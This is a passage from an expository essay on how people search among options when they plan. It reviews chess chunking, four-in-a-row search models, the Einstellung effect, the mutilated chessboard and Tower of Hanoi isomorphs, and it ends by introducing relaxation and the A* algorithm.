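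Judging a game takes much more work. The program's imagined games had a median length of about 15 moves. On a 10 × 10 board, imagining a game of that length means scoring 100 + 99 + … + 86 = 1,395 moves, and imagining six means scoring 8,370. Participants spent roughly two minutes on each game, so anyone who followed the program literally would have had to score about 70 moves a second.

People probably don't score moves one at a time like this. They may take in much of the board at a glance or ignore the empty parts. Once a player has three in a row with room for a fourth, a program that checked only the ends of lines would nearly always choose the same move as one that checked every square. The experiments did not test whether people consider every legal move, so we can't tell how many they compared.

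Even so, the Intuitive Gamer clearly searches in the narrow sense, examining far more base moves than the three or so a chess Master typically mentions. Good evidence that newcomers don't look far ahead therefore doesn't show that they examine few candidates.

### Best-first search in four-in-a-row

The four-in-a-row players whom van Opheusden and colleagues studied had more experience of a single game. The 36-square board allows about 12 million billion unfinished positions, so players have to be selective. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* (Holton, van Opheusden and colleagues, 2025) describes the program that researchers use to model how people play.

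The program scores a position by counting patterns such as two or three pieces in a row. It then uses best-first search, which always explores the line of play that currently looks best for both sides. In an example from Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma (2023), *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*, Black has two candidate moves, worth 2.3 and 1.8. The program explores the 2.3 move first and finds a reply by White that would leave Black with only 0.3. The 1.8 move now looks better, so the program explores it next.

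The program also prunes, dropping any move that scores too far below the best one and never returning to it. An empty board allows 36 × 35 × 34 × 33 × 32 sequences of five plies, or about 45 million. Keeping only five moves at each step would leave 3,125.

Pruning can rule out a move that looks bad at first but would turn out to be good. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) asked participants to plan sequences of moves that brought gains and losses. Participants tended to stop considering a sequence as soon as it ran into a large loss, even when later gains would have more than made up for it.

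After each round, the program has a fixed chance of stopping. Researchers fit this chance and nine other settings to each person's moves. The others include how often the program overlooks a pattern and how often it moves at random, because a player who looks ahead can still make a weak move.

Holton and colleagues then ran each person's fitted program, the one that plays most like that person, ten times on each of 5,482 positions. They defined the person's planning depth as the average length of the line that the program rated best.

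Van Opheusden and colleagues found that planning depth increased with expertise, both in the laboratory and among users of a mobile app. Depth rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of search rounds, so a small increase in depth can require much more search.

### What the 636 rounds mean

Collins and colleagues used the average of 636 rounds from the four-in-a-row data as the setting for their Expert Gamer. The original program can stop after any round, so the length of individual searches varies widely. If the chance of stopping after each round is 1 in 636, half of all searches end within about 440 rounds.

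A round also covers more than one candidate, because the program scores every legal move from the position it is exploring. On the four-in-a-row board, the Expert Gamer evaluated about 13,700 positions per move, or roughly 22 per round.

This is far more than the few dozen positions that chess players typically mention, even allowing for positions they consider but don't mention. Much of the difference probably arises because the program scores moves that a player would never consider and evaluates positions only by counting simple patterns.

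Some evidence suggests that the program captures real differences in how people plan. Van Opheusden and colleagues used it to predict players' response times and eye movements as well as their moves. Holton and colleagues compared ten people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, with eight people who had damage elsewhere and 30 healthy volunteers. People with damage to this region often have trouble planning in daily life. In the game, the ten planned less deeply according to the program and overlooked more patterns. This suggests that the depth estimate reflects a real difference between players, though the groups were small.

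People may not go through the search program's steps. Kuperwajs and colleagues trained neural networks on almost ten million games from the mobile app. Their best network predicts a person's move directly from the board, without building a tree of possible moves. It still gave the moves people made about 1.35 times the probability that the search program gave them. They then used the network to find weaknesses in the search program. One revision to how the program weighs defence closed about a tenth of the gap.

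The network's success shows that a program can predict people's moves well without going through the same steps, so the search program is more useful for comparing how deeply people plan than for counting the positions they examine. People may still search, because the network could have learned to reproduce the results of a search from so many examples.

### People look further ahead when they have to

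Newcomers to a game may also look only one ply ahead because they see no need to look further. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025) tested whether people adjust how far ahead they plan to suit the problem. Participants had 60 seconds to collect every gem on a grid by drawing a path on a phone screen, without visiting any point twice. They could undo steps if they got stuck.

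In some problems, the player can succeed by always heading for the nearest gem. In others, this leads to a dead end, and the player has to plan a route through as many as eight gems before moving. To measure how much planning each problem required, the researchers used eight versions of a program. The simplest finds the shortest route to one gem, follows it and plans again, while the others plan for two to eight gems at a time. A problem's required depth is the smallest number of gems the program must plan for at a time to solve it.

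The researchers then compared the programs with the path each person drew before first turning back. For every required depth from one to eight, the program that planned exactly that far matched people best. People seemed to plan only as far ahead as each problem required.

This is good evidence against a fixed planning depth, but weaker evidence about how people plan. Someone who collects every gem at the first attempt will look like a deep planner, even if they simply saw the right route. It is also unclear how people would know how far to plan before they started. They might try the obvious route in their heads, notice a dead end and only then look further. The analysis included only the 65 of 160 recruits who tried at least 80 of the 90 problems, and they may have been unusually keen planners.

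People don't always plan even when planning would help. Holton and colleagues used another task in which participants chose one of two colours, each of which usually led to its own pair of shapes. They then chose a shape, which might win them a reward. Thinking two steps ahead would have helped them choose the right colour, but the researchers found little evidence of planning in any group, including the healthy volunteers.

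### Why a few samples can be enough

It may be reasonable to judge a game from six imagined playthroughs, because imagining more takes time. Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) argue in *One and done?* that people who have many decisions to make can often do best by basing each one on very few samples (imagined outcomes, such as single playthroughs).

To see why, suppose someone repeatedly has to guess which of two outcomes will happen. The probability of the first outcome, *p*, varies from case to case, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally common. If they knew *p* exactly each time, they would always choose the more likely outcome and be right 75% of the time.

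Now suppose the person doesn't know *p* but can imagine outcomes that occur with the right probabilities. If they imagine one outcome and choose it, they are right with probability *p*<sup>2</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup>, which averages 67% over all values of *p*. Choosing the majority of three imagined outcomes raises this average to 70%, and using five raises it to 71.4%. The first imagined outcome raises accuracy from 50% to 67%, and all further ones together can add only about 8 percentage points.

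Suppose each sample, or imagined outcome, takes one second and acting on the choice takes ten. Someone who uses one sample makes 3.6 correct choices a minute, compared with 3.2 for three samples and 2.9 for five. In this example, three samples are better than one only when acting takes more than 39 times as long as taking one sample.

The argument works best when mistakes do little harm and there is another decision to make. In chess, a single blunder can lose the game, so spending longer on each move makes sense. The argument also assumes that the samples are realistic, because more samples can't correct a mistake that affects all of them. For example, if completing a line loses the game, a player who forgets this rule will misjudge the game just as badly after six hundred imagined playthroughs as after six.

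## How do a few good candidates come to mind, and when do they mislead?

A chess Master who considers only three of the thirty or more legal moves must somehow find those three without examining the rest. The usual explanation is that the player recognizes a familiar pattern and remembers a move that tends to go with it. Fire officers and people deciding what to have for dinner seem to find their options in a similar way.

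Recognition saves a lot of work, but it can only bring to mind what someone already knows. People often settle for a familiar idea that is good but not the best. Some fail to see a better idea even while they are looking for one.

### How a pattern suggests a move

Suppose Black has an isolated pawn, meaning no other black pawns are on the columns next to it. A white knight directly in front of that pawn is hard to dislodge because no black pawn can attack it. Experienced players know this, so when they see an isolated pawn, they think of putting a knight in front of it without having to compare that move with thirty others first.

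*Expert Chess Memory* (Gobet and Simon, 1998) describes the theory behind this example, which Simon developed with William Chase in 1973. Players store thousands of familiar patterns, called chunks, in long-term memory, and many chunks are linked to moves. When a player recognises a chunk, a linked move comes to mind, and the player imagines making it. The imagined position contains new patterns, which suggest the next moves.

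Gobet and Simon emphasise this last step because critics such as Holding thought the theory explained only how players find candidate moves in the current position. In the theory, players also use recognition to find candidates at every point as they look ahead, and they use search to check them, though recognition alone is hardly search in the narrow sense.

### What players remember after five seconds

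Most of the evidence for chunks comes from memory experiments. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) tested one master, one Class A player and one beginner. Each looked at a position for five seconds, then tried to rebuild it on an empty board. With positions of 24 to 26 pieces from the middle of real games, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly at the first attempt, the Class A player eight and the beginner four.

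Chase and Simon then arranged the same pieces at random. The master lost his advantage, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions. So the master's memory was not better in general. Chase and Simon proposed that short-term memory holds only a few items, but each item can be a whole chunk. Someone who has room for five items and remembers 20 pieces must be storing about four pieces in each.

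To find out where one chunk ended and the next began, Chase and Simon also had the players copy a position that stayed in view. Players glanced at the position, placed a few pieces and glanced again. They rarely took more than two seconds between pieces placed after the same glance. Chase and Simon therefore treated a pause of more than two seconds in the memory task as the start of a new chunk.

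The limit seems to separate real groups of pieces. Pieces that players placed in quick succession were next to each other, of the same colour or defending one another far more often than chance would predict. Pieces placed on either side of a long pause were related in these ways about as often as two pieces chosen at random from the board. Of the 77 chunks that Chase and Simon identified for the master, 60 were standard patterns: chains of pawns, a castled king with its defenders, or groups of pieces of one colour.

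Chase and Simon expected the master to remember larger chunks than the weaker players, but not more of them. In positions from the middle of games, his first chunk was larger, averaging 3.8 pieces compared with the beginner's 2.4. But he also remembered more chunks, 7.7 compared with 5.3. They suggested that he might have organised his chunks into larger groups, or worked out where some pieces probably stood.

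Later experiments also changed the finding about random positions. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) reviewed 13 experiments and found that the strongest players remembered more than the weakest in all but Chase and Simon's. If skill made no difference, the strongest players would do better in 12 or more of the 13 experiments less than twice in a thousand times.

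The advantage is small, though. An extra 400 rating points goes with about one more piece recalled on a random board, compared with about five in a real position. Gobet and Simon think random boards contain a few familiar patterns by accident, and that players who know more patterns notice more of them. Their computer simulations support this explanation. A small remaining advantage is therefore what one would expect if players rely on chunks.

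### From chunks to templates

Holding doubted that chunks of a few pieces, mostly pawns, could suggest good moves. Gobet and Simon reply that pawns tell a player a lot about where the other pieces belong, but they accept that small chunks may not explain enough. They also think that Chase and Simon underestimated the size of chunks. The master in the 1973 study was out of practice and did worse than other masters. Players also picked up several pieces at once, so the number they could hold may have limited how large their chunks appeared. In Gobet and Simon's own experiments, masters used substantially larger chunks.

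The original theory had more trouble explaining why players can do another task between seeing a position and rebuilding it, and still remember most of it. According to the theory, the other task should have displaced the chunks from short-term memory. Players must therefore move some information into long-term memory within seconds, faster than the theory allowed.

Gobet and Simon's solution was the template, a large pattern with a fixed core and slots for details that vary. A template for a common opening might include the pawns and the castled king, with slots for the current positions of a bishop and a rook. A player can fill the slots in seconds, but builds the template slowly, from chunks that recur. Templates are also linked to plans and typical moves, so a player who recognises one can see what to aim for as well as what to play next.

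Estimates of how many chunks an expert needs depend on what counts as the same pattern. Simon and a colleague used a computer simulation to estimate 10,000 to 100,000, which people often shorten to 50,000. Holding thought 2,500 might be enough if players recognised a pattern wherever it appeared on the board. But players remembered positions less well when researchers mirrored them or shifted their patterns sideways. This suggests that location is part of the pattern, which supports the larger estimate.

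These experiments are good evidence that strong players recognise familiar groups of pieces. They provide much less evidence about whether the groups suggest good moves, because someone can remember a position well without knowing what to play.

### How good is the first idea?

In a more direct test, *Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess* (Klein, Wolf and colleagues, 1995) had players think aloud about chess positions and found that the first moves they considered were generally good.

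In *Take The First*, Johnson and Raab (2003) turned this idea into a general model. They showed handball players videos of attacks, stopped each video and asked what the player with the ball should do. According to their take-the-first heuristic, experienced people think of options roughly in order of quality, stop after a few and usually choose the first.

In *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?*, Medvegy, Raab and colleagues (2022) tested the heuristic with 34 chess players and four positions. Players had 15 seconds to write down the move they thought best, 45 seconds to list other moves they were considering, and another four minutes to calculate before making a final choice. Two grandmasters, helped by a chess program, rated each move from 1 (a blunder) to 5 (the best move).

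| Group | Players | Average rating | Moves listed | Average move quality (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masters | 10 | 2506 | 3.58 | 3.75 |
| Experts | 14 | 2227 | 3.04 | 3.26 |
| Advanced players | 10 | 1659 | 2.75 | 2.60 |

The Masters' first moves were significantly better than their second and third. In the other two groups, the order made no reliable difference. The Masters' moves after 15 seconds were about as good as their final choices, whereas the other groups improved with more time.

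This result may support take-the-first among Masters less strongly than it appears to. With only ten Masters and four positions, the evidence that extra time helped them less than it helped weaker players was not statistically significant. The instructions also asked players to write their best move first. A Master can think of several moves in 15 seconds and reject all but one, so the first move written down may not have been the first one considered.

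Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, repeated the experiment online with 92 weaker players. The quality of their moves did not differ reliably from the first to the fourth, and they kept their first move as their final choice only 37% of the time. Raab and colleagues conclude that the players' intuitive choices were no worse than their deliberate ones. But move quality averaged 2.32 under time pressure and 2.93 without it, so the extra time seems to have helped.

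Good first ideas therefore seem to require a lot of experience. In both experiments, though, the stronger players tended to list more moves, although the difference was not significant in the smaller one. Gobet's Swiss Masters, however, considered fewer base moves than Class A players. This discrepancy may come from the instructions. A player who recognises many plausible moves can list more of them when asked, but may analyse only a few when free to choose.

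### Fire commanders

Gary Klein's study of first ideas grew out of interviews in the 1980s, when he and his colleagues asked experienced fire commanders about difficult decisions they had made. They found signs that a commander had compared options in fewer than one in eight decisions. Klein had expected the commanders to compare at least two.

Klein called the process the commanders described "recognition-primed decision making". A commander recognises the type of situation, thinks of the usual response and imagines carrying it out. If it seems likely to work, the commander gives the order, and otherwise adjusts the plan or goes on to the next idea.

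In one of Klein's cases, a rescue team had to save a woman hanging from the supports of a road sign above a highway. The officer in charge first thought of a rescue harness. He imagined attaching it to her, realised that moving her into position would be dangerous, and rejected it. He rejected another type of strap for similar reasons, then chose a ladder belt. He considered several candidates, but he judged them one at a time and stopped at the first that seemed good enough.

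Interviews like these are weak evidence for how many options someone considered. A commander may forget an idea he rejected within a second, or never have been aware of it. People also tend to remember their decisions as more orderly than they were. Nor can the interviews show whether another plan would have worked better. They are better evidence for Klein's narrower claim that commanders rarely compare options deliberately.

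### What comes to mind in everyday decisions

Someone deciding what to have for dinner could choose from hundreds of dishes, but only a few come to mind. In *How we know what not to think*, Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019) reviewed research on many kinds of thinking and concluded that people tend to consider actions that are both likely and generally valuable.

*Habits of thought generate candidate actions for choice* (2016) describes a two-stage process. First, people think of a few options that have usually been good in the past, whether or not they suit the present situation. Then they work out which of these would be best now. The first stage takes little effort because it relies on stored values.

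Suppose someone choosing a dish for tonight considers five of 100 possible dishes. Five picked at random would include the best dish for tonight only 5% of the time. If the five are instead picked at random from the person's 20 favourites, and the best dish is among those favourites 80% of the time, the chance rises to 0.8 × 5/20, or 20%. But a dish outside the 20 favourites never comes to mind, however well it would suit tonight's guests.

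Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2021) tested the theory in nine experiments with 3,972 people. In one, participants first learned how much each month was worth in a game. The researchers then asked them to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet, which had nothing to do with what the months were worth. May is the best answer because its third letter is Y, and November is second best.

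Participants were more likely to think of months that had been worth a lot in the first game, even though those values no longer mattered. When they chose among the months they had thought of, their choices depended on the third letter, and the old values had little influence. The researchers could separate these two stages because the months' old values were unrelated to their values based on the third letter. The method depends on people accurately reporting which months came to mind.

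An option's general value probably doesn't fully explain why it comes to mind. In the experiments in *What Comes to Mind?*, people gave the first number that came to mind for how many hours of television a person could watch in a day. Their answers tended to fall between the amounts they considered average and ideal. More recently, Tracey Mills and Jonathan Phillips ran seven experiments with over 2,000 people and found, Nautilus reports, that what comes to mind within a category depends on more than what is typical or what people value.

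### When a familiar solution blocks a better one

In 1942, the psychologist Abraham Luchins published experiments showing how a method that works can stop people from noticing a better one. He asked people to measure out an amount of water using three jars. In an early problem, the jars held 21, 127 and 3 units, and the goal was 100. The solution is to fill the 127-unit jar, then pour from it to fill the 21-unit jar once and the 3-unit jar twice, since 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100. The same method solved the next few problems.

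Participants then got a problem with jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a goal of 20. The familiar method still works, because 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20, but so does 23 − 3. Most people who had practised the long method used it again, while nearly everyone who hadn't practised used the short one. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set or attitude.

Repeating a long method that works is not much of a mistake, because it saves the effort of looking for another. But Luchins also included a problem that the long method could not solve, with jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and a goal of 25. That method gives 42, and the answer is simply 28 − 3. Many of the people who had practised the long method failed to solve the problem, whereas nearly everyone who had not practised it succeeded.

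Practice had made people worse at a problem they could otherwise solve easily, and here evaluating too few candidates does seem to be part of the cause. There are only six ways to add two of the jars or subtract a smaller one from a larger one, and anyone who had checked all six would have found the answer.

The effect also occurs among experts. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, gave chess players positions with two winning solutions, a well-known sequence and a shorter, less familiar one. The players had to find the shortest win, but many found only the familiar sequence. In a second version of the position, a small change made the familiar sequence impossible. Players were much better at finding the shorter one in this version, so they had been capable of finding it in the first.

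The familiar solution reduced the experts' performance to about that of players three standard deviations (roughly 600 rating points) weaker. The strongest players were the least affected. So expertise seems to help people move past familiar ideas, even though it also gives them more of them to get stuck on.

The same researchers recorded players' eye movements. After finding the familiar solution, players said they were looking for a better one. But they kept looking at the squares involved in the first solution and gave little attention to those that mattered for the shorter one. More time might not have helped much, because they were still searching, but in the wrong part of the board.

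The players' reports were probably sincere, which is a problem for studies that rely on thinking aloud. Someone who says "I'm looking for something better" may not be considering anything new.

In 2013, Heather Sheridan and Eyal Reingold found that the effect depends on how good the familiar move is. Players who chose the familiar move when it was good but not the best kept looking at it throughout the problem, but all the experts and most of the novices avoided it when it was a blunder. People can usually reject a bad idea by checking it, but checking an adequate idea confirms that it works and gives them no reason to think there is a better one.

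### Following one approach to the end

Alan Schoenfeld, who studies how people learn mathematics, found a similar problem on a larger scale. In the 1980s, he recorded students working on unfamiliar problems for about 20 minutes. He divided each recording into periods of reading, analysing, exploring, planning, carrying out a plan and checking. In about 60% of the attempts, students read the problem, quickly chose an approach and pursued it until they ran out of time, without asking whether it was working.

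In one recording, two students had to find the largest triangle that fits inside a circle and prove their answer. They guessed correctly that its three sides should be equal, then spent the rest of the session trying to calculate its area. When Schoenfeld asked how the area would help them, they couldn't say. Knowing the area would not have shown that every other triangle was smaller.

The students had to judge whether each line of the calculation was right, but they evaluated their overall approach at most once, at the beginning. A transcript would therefore show many steps and evaluations, and a reader who counted only the steps could easily miss the mistake.

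Schoenfeld also recorded a mathematician working on a geometry problem after years away from the subject. He spent more than half his time trying to understand the problem, and he thought of many approaches that would have led nowhere. He solved it when many students who remembered more geometry had failed, partly because he was willing to drop each of these approaches after a short time.

Schoenfeld taught this habit in a course on problem solving. While students worked, he asked them what they were doing, why, and how it would help. After the course, fewer than 20% of their attempts followed a single approach to the end without review. The course also taught other methods, so it is hard to say how much the questions alone contributed.

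## How does abstraction make a problem smaller?

Recognition brings good options to mind but doesn't change the problem. A solver can also change the problem by using an abstraction, which is a description that leaves out some of the details. This makes the problem smaller because situations that differ only in those details count as one state.

A good abstraction can remove the need for trial and error. But people often take a long time to find one, and some psychologists think finding one is itself a kind of search.

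### The mutilated chessboard

In 1946, the philosopher Max Black published a puzzle about a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners cut off. The task is to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, or to show that it is impossible.

Most people start by placing dominoes. They always fail, because the task is impossible, but each failure rules out only one arrangement. The number of complete coverings of an ordinary board shows roughly how fast the possibilities multiply. A 4 × 4 board has 36, a 6 × 6 board has 6,728 and a full chessboard has 12,988,816. Even on a 4 × 4 board with two opposite corners removed, someone who always fills the first empty square, going row by row, must make 33 placements in total before every option has failed.

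The colours of the squares make all this unnecessary. Opposite corners have the same colour, so the cut board has 30 squares of one colour and 32 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour. After 30 dominoes, the two remaining squares therefore have the same colour, and no domino can cover both.

In this argument, the solver ignores where the dominoes are and tracks only the number of uncovered squares of each colour. These numbers start at (30, 32), and each domino lowers both by one until they reach (0, 2), when no more dominoes can be placed. There are only 31 states, with at most one possible move from each, so the branching factor is 1.

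Because counting colours ignores the squares' positions, equal numbers don't prove that a covering exists, although unequal numbers do prove that it's impossible. Suppose someone cuts the two neighbours of a corner square from a full chessboard, along with two squares of the other colour elsewhere. Each colour has 30 squares left, but no domino can cover the isolated corner.

The choice of description matters to computers too. In 1964, the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed the puzzle as a hard test for programs that prove theorems. If a program describes the puzzle only in terms of squares and dominoes, the number of steps that one standard method of proof needs grows exponentially with the size of the board.

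### How long people take to notice the colours

Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon gave people this puzzle for *In Search of Insight* (1990). One participant, a graduate student in chemical engineering, worked on it for 18 hours and filled 61 pages of a notebook without solving it.

Kaplan and Simon also compared four versions of the board. One had blank squares, another had the usual two colours, a third had the words "black" and "pink" on alternate squares, and the fourth had "bread" and "butter". People with the bread-and-butter board solved the puzzle about twice as fast as people with the blank board and needed fewer hints. The other two groups fell in between.

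All three marked boards contain the information needed for the proof. But chessboards always have colours, so people may treat the colours as decoration, while an unusual pair of words makes them wonder why it is there. "Bread" and "butter" are also a familiar pair, which may make it easier to notice that each domino covers one square with each word.

Knowing chess also helps. In *When the Solution Is on the Doorstep* (2019), chess players solved the puzzle more often than other people, but their "Aha!" experience was weaker. They had no advantage on a puzzle about rearranging eight coins. So they probably found the useful description more easily because they knew chess, not because they were better at finding new descriptions in general.

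### Is finding the new description a search?

Kaplan and Simon argued that someone who gives up on placing dominoes begins to search among descriptions of the puzzle instead. She might think about the shape of the board, its symmetry or the number of squares in each row. There are too many such features to try them all, so something has to narrow the choice.

Hints, prior knowledge and whatever stands out on the board can all do this. Kaplan and Simon emphasised a heuristic they called "notice invariants", which means looking for what stays the same in every failed attempt. Whenever someone places 30 dominoes, the two uncovered squares have the same colour. A few failures are enough to reveal this, so early trial and error is useful even though it can't solve the puzzle directly.

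*What makes an insight problem?* describes Kaplan and Simon's work as an exception among theories that treat thinking as information processing, which had had little success with insight. A weakness of their account is that nobody can list the possible descriptions of a puzzle in advance, the way a researcher can list all 27 states of the three-disk Tower of Hanoi. This makes it easy to say, after someone has found a good description, that she must have searched for it.

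*A computational model of scientific insight* (Langley and Jones, 1986) discusses Newell's even broader claim that all cognitive behaviour involves search through some problem space. If researchers can choose the problem space after observing the behaviour, it is hard to see what experiment could count against the claim.

It is easier to test how many ideas people try before they find the right one. Karl Duncker's box problem, from the first half of the twentieth century, provides some figures. Given matches and a box of tacks, participants have to fix a candle to a wall so that it burns normally. The solution is to tack the box to the wall and stand the candle in it.

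Kaplan (1988) reports in *AHA!* that when the tacks lay outside the box, everyone solved the problem, after an average of 1.3 other proposals. When the tacks were in the box, only 42.9% solved it, after an average of 2.3. That percentage would fit three people out of seven, so it is very rough. People seem to have seen the full box as a container of tacks rather than something that could hold a candle.

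Sam Glucksberg and Robert Weisberg found that labels can have a similar effect. They showed people a picture of the objects and varied which ones had a printed name.

| Labels in the picture | Solved the problem | First solution used the box |
|---|---|---|
| Every object, including the box | 100% | 95% |
| None | 85% | 65% |
| Only the tacks | 77.1% | 54.3% |

One or two wrong proposals are not much of a search in the narrow sense. But people may have considered ideas they never proposed, and Kaplan's own model shows why the number of proposals is hard to interpret. The model is a network of connected units, one for each physically possible idea, such as melting the candle with a match. The ideas compete until one is more active than the rest, and that idea becomes the network's proposal. If it is wrong, the network suppresses it and the competition starts again.

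The network solved the problem on its fourth proposal when the box and the tacks were separate items, and on its tenth when the box of tacks was one item. With extra emphasis on the tacks, it got stuck after 11 proposals. This order of difficulty matches the human results, but most people in the tacks-only condition solved the problem. In the easy version, the count is four ideas if we include only proposals, and many times more if we include every idea that competed in each round, although the program doesn't compare those ideas one by one.

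Most researchers now explain problem solving as search combined with changes in how the solver describes the problem. In a puzzle George Katona devised, 16 matchsticks form five squares, and the solver has to move three sticks so that four squares remain. Four squares have 16 sides, so they can use every stick only if no two squares share a side. A solver who notices this has far fewer moves to consider.

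*Insight and Search in Katona's Five-Square Problem* tested 168 people on this puzzle. Some got hints about where to start searching, and others got hints about changing their description of the problem. Neither kind of hint made much difference by itself. The researchers explain insight as an interplay between searching and redescribing the problem, in which the solver's current description determines which moves they consider.

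This could also explain why solutions seem to arrive suddenly. *An Elaboration Account of Insight* (MacLellan, 2011) suggests that people get stuck because their heuristics steer them in the wrong direction. Reformulating the problem gives them better heuristics, and the remaining search is so quick that it doesn't feel like a search.

### The same puzzle in disguise

The way a problem is described can make it harder without making it larger. Kenneth Kotovsky, John Hayes and Herbert Simon showed this in 1985 with disguised versions of the three-disk Tower of Hanoi. Psychologists call such versions isomorphs because their states and moves correspond one-to-one with those of the original puzzle.

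Two of the disguises involve three monsters of different sizes, each holding crystal globes. In one, the monsters pass globes to each other, and in the other, they make their globes grow or shrink.

| Tower of Hanoi | Passing globes | Changing sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Three disks | Three globes | Three monsters, each with one globe |
| Three pegs | Three monsters | Three possible sizes for a globe |
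| Only the smallest disk on a peg can move | A monster can pass on only its largest globe | If globes are the same size, only the one held by the largest monster can change |
| A disk can't go on top of a smaller one | A globe can't go to a monster that holds a larger one | A globe can't become the same size as one held by a larger monster |

All three puzzles have 27 states, yet people took about 16 times as long to solve the hardest isomorphs as the easiest, roughly half an hour compared with two minutes. Changing sizes took about twice as long as passing globes.

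Kotovsky and colleagues found that people spent most of their time exploring without much progress, then finished in a quick run of moves once they had learned to plan two moves together. Learning this took longer in the harder versions because applying the rules used so much of their memory. With real disks, the solver can see that a large disk won't fit on a small one. In the size-changing version, she has to remember the rule, work out which monsters it concerns and imagine globes that don't exist yet.

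On a puzzle like this, someone without a good abstraction may still examine few candidates, simply because each one takes so much effort to check.

People may also learn to handle such a puzzle without being able to say what they have learned. *Implicit Learning in Problem Solving* examined a related puzzle, Balls and Boxes, whose isomorphs place different demands on working memory (the information a person can keep in mind at one time). The researchers unexpectedly found that the learning was largely unconscious, so a think-aloud protocol would miss it.

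### What physicists see in a problem

Experts often know a useful way to describe a problem before they start solving it. In 1981, Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser asked eight doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates who had taken one mechanics course to sort 24 textbook problems into groups with similar solutions.

Both groups made about eight or nine piles on average, but they put different problems together. The undergraduates tended to sort problems by the objects in them, such as springs or inclined planes. The doctoral students sorted them by the physical principle that would solve them, so a problem about a spring could go with one about a sliding block if both required conservation of energy.

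Using conservation of energy is the same kind of abstraction as counting colours. A solver needs only the total energy at the start and at the end. If there is no friction, the shape of the slope in between doesn't matter, so infinitely many slopes become one problem.

The sorting task shows which similarities people notice when asked to look for them, but not whether this knowledge reduces the number of equations they try. Jill Larkin and colleagues addressed that question more directly by recording people as they solved problems. They reported in *Science* in 1980 that experts tend to work forward from the quantities they know, while novices tend to work backward from the one they need to find.

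Suppose a train starts from rest, speeds up at a constant rate and reaches 20 metres per second after 200 metres. How long does this take? A novice might look for an equation that contains time and choose *v* = *at*, which says that speed equals acceleration multiplied by time. The acceleration is unknown, so finding it becomes a subgoal. The equation *v*<sup>2</sup> = 2*ad*, where *d* is distance, gives an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared. The first equation then gives a time of 20 seconds.

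An expert might instead see that the average speed must be half of 20, or 10 metres per second. At that speed, 200 metres take 20 seconds. She solves the problem without setting subgoals or looking for an equation that contains the unknown.

The novice uses means-ends analysis, which the expert can skip because she recognises the type of problem and knows which quantity to calculate first. Working forward is risky on a difficult problem, because most of the quantities one could calculate don't help solve it. Textbook exercises are easy for a physicist, but experts may well work backward too when they are less sure of the solution. Larkin's finding is therefore better evidence about how physicists solve familiar problems than about how they discover anything new.

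### Leaving obstacles off the map

People also simplify problems they have only just seen. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, published in *Nature* in 2022, Mark Ho and colleagues studied how people find their way through a maze on a screen. They proposed that people plan with a mental map that contains only some of the obstacles. Their formula for the value of a simplified map *c* is:

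V(*c*) = U(plan made with *c*) − C(*c*)

U measures how well the plan works in the real maze, which includes the obstacles the map leaves out. C measures the effort of keeping the map in mind, which Ho and colleagues set equal to the number of obstacles on the map.

In an invented example with seven obstacles, each step subtracts one point, and so does each obstacle shown on the map. With an empty map, the person walks into a dead end and needs 18 steps, so the value is −18. With a map that shows only the wall that causes the dead end, she needs 12 steps, and the value is −12 − 1 = −13. A complete map also leads to a 12-step route, but its value is −12 − 7 = −19. The map with one obstacle is the best of the three, and the complete map is slightly worse than the empty one.

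In the experiments, people moved through mazes and then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They tended to report being more aware of the obstacles included in the model's map. The researchers also tested people's memory of the obstacles. In another version, they hid each obstacle until people moved the cursor over it, which showed what people looked at without relying on their later reports. These measures also supported the model, even after the researchers accounted for simpler explanations, such as people noticing whatever was close to their route.

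Ho and colleagues' theory describes which map would be worth having, but it doesn't explain how people find that map. Seven obstacles, each either on or off the map, give 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 possible maps. Planning with every one and comparing the results would take far more work than planning once with the complete map, so people must have some easier way of getting close to the right one.

Attention may be part of the answer. In a follow-up study, *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* (2025), da Silva Castanheira, Shea and Fleming found that obstacles close to each other tended to enter or stay out of people's awareness together. People found it easier to build a useful map when the relevant obstacles were all on the left or right side of the maze and could be attended to as a group. The effect differed a lot between individuals. If attention selects whole areas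 at once, a person has far fewer maps to choose from, but will sometimes include an irrelevant obstacle because it is next to an important one.

### Removing the walls of a maze

Leaving an obstacle off a map is a form of relaxation, which means dropping some of a problem's constraints. John Wentworth's essay *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022) illustrates this with a trip to the grocery store. The shopper needs enough time, enough petrol and a way to keep the frozen food cold. He first ignores everything except time and looks for long enough gaps in his calendar. There are only a few, so he has far fewer plans to consider when he brings the other constraints back.

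Relaxing a problem makes it easier but not necessarily smaller. A maze without walls has more open squares than the original, but it is easier because the shortest route is obvious.

Relaxing the problem by removing the maze's walls keeps every existing route open and adds new ones, so the shortest route without walls is never longer than the shortest route with them. If h(*n*) is the distance from square *n* to the goal without walls, and h\*(*n*) is the true distance, then h(*n*) ≤ h\*(*n*) for every square. Computer scientists call an estimate admissible if it never exceeds the true value.

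A\* (pronounced "A star"), a search algorithm from 1968, uses such estimates to decide where to look next. For each square it has reached, it adds the number of steps taken so far, g(*n*), to the estimated number remaining:

f(*n*) = g(*n*) + h(*n*)

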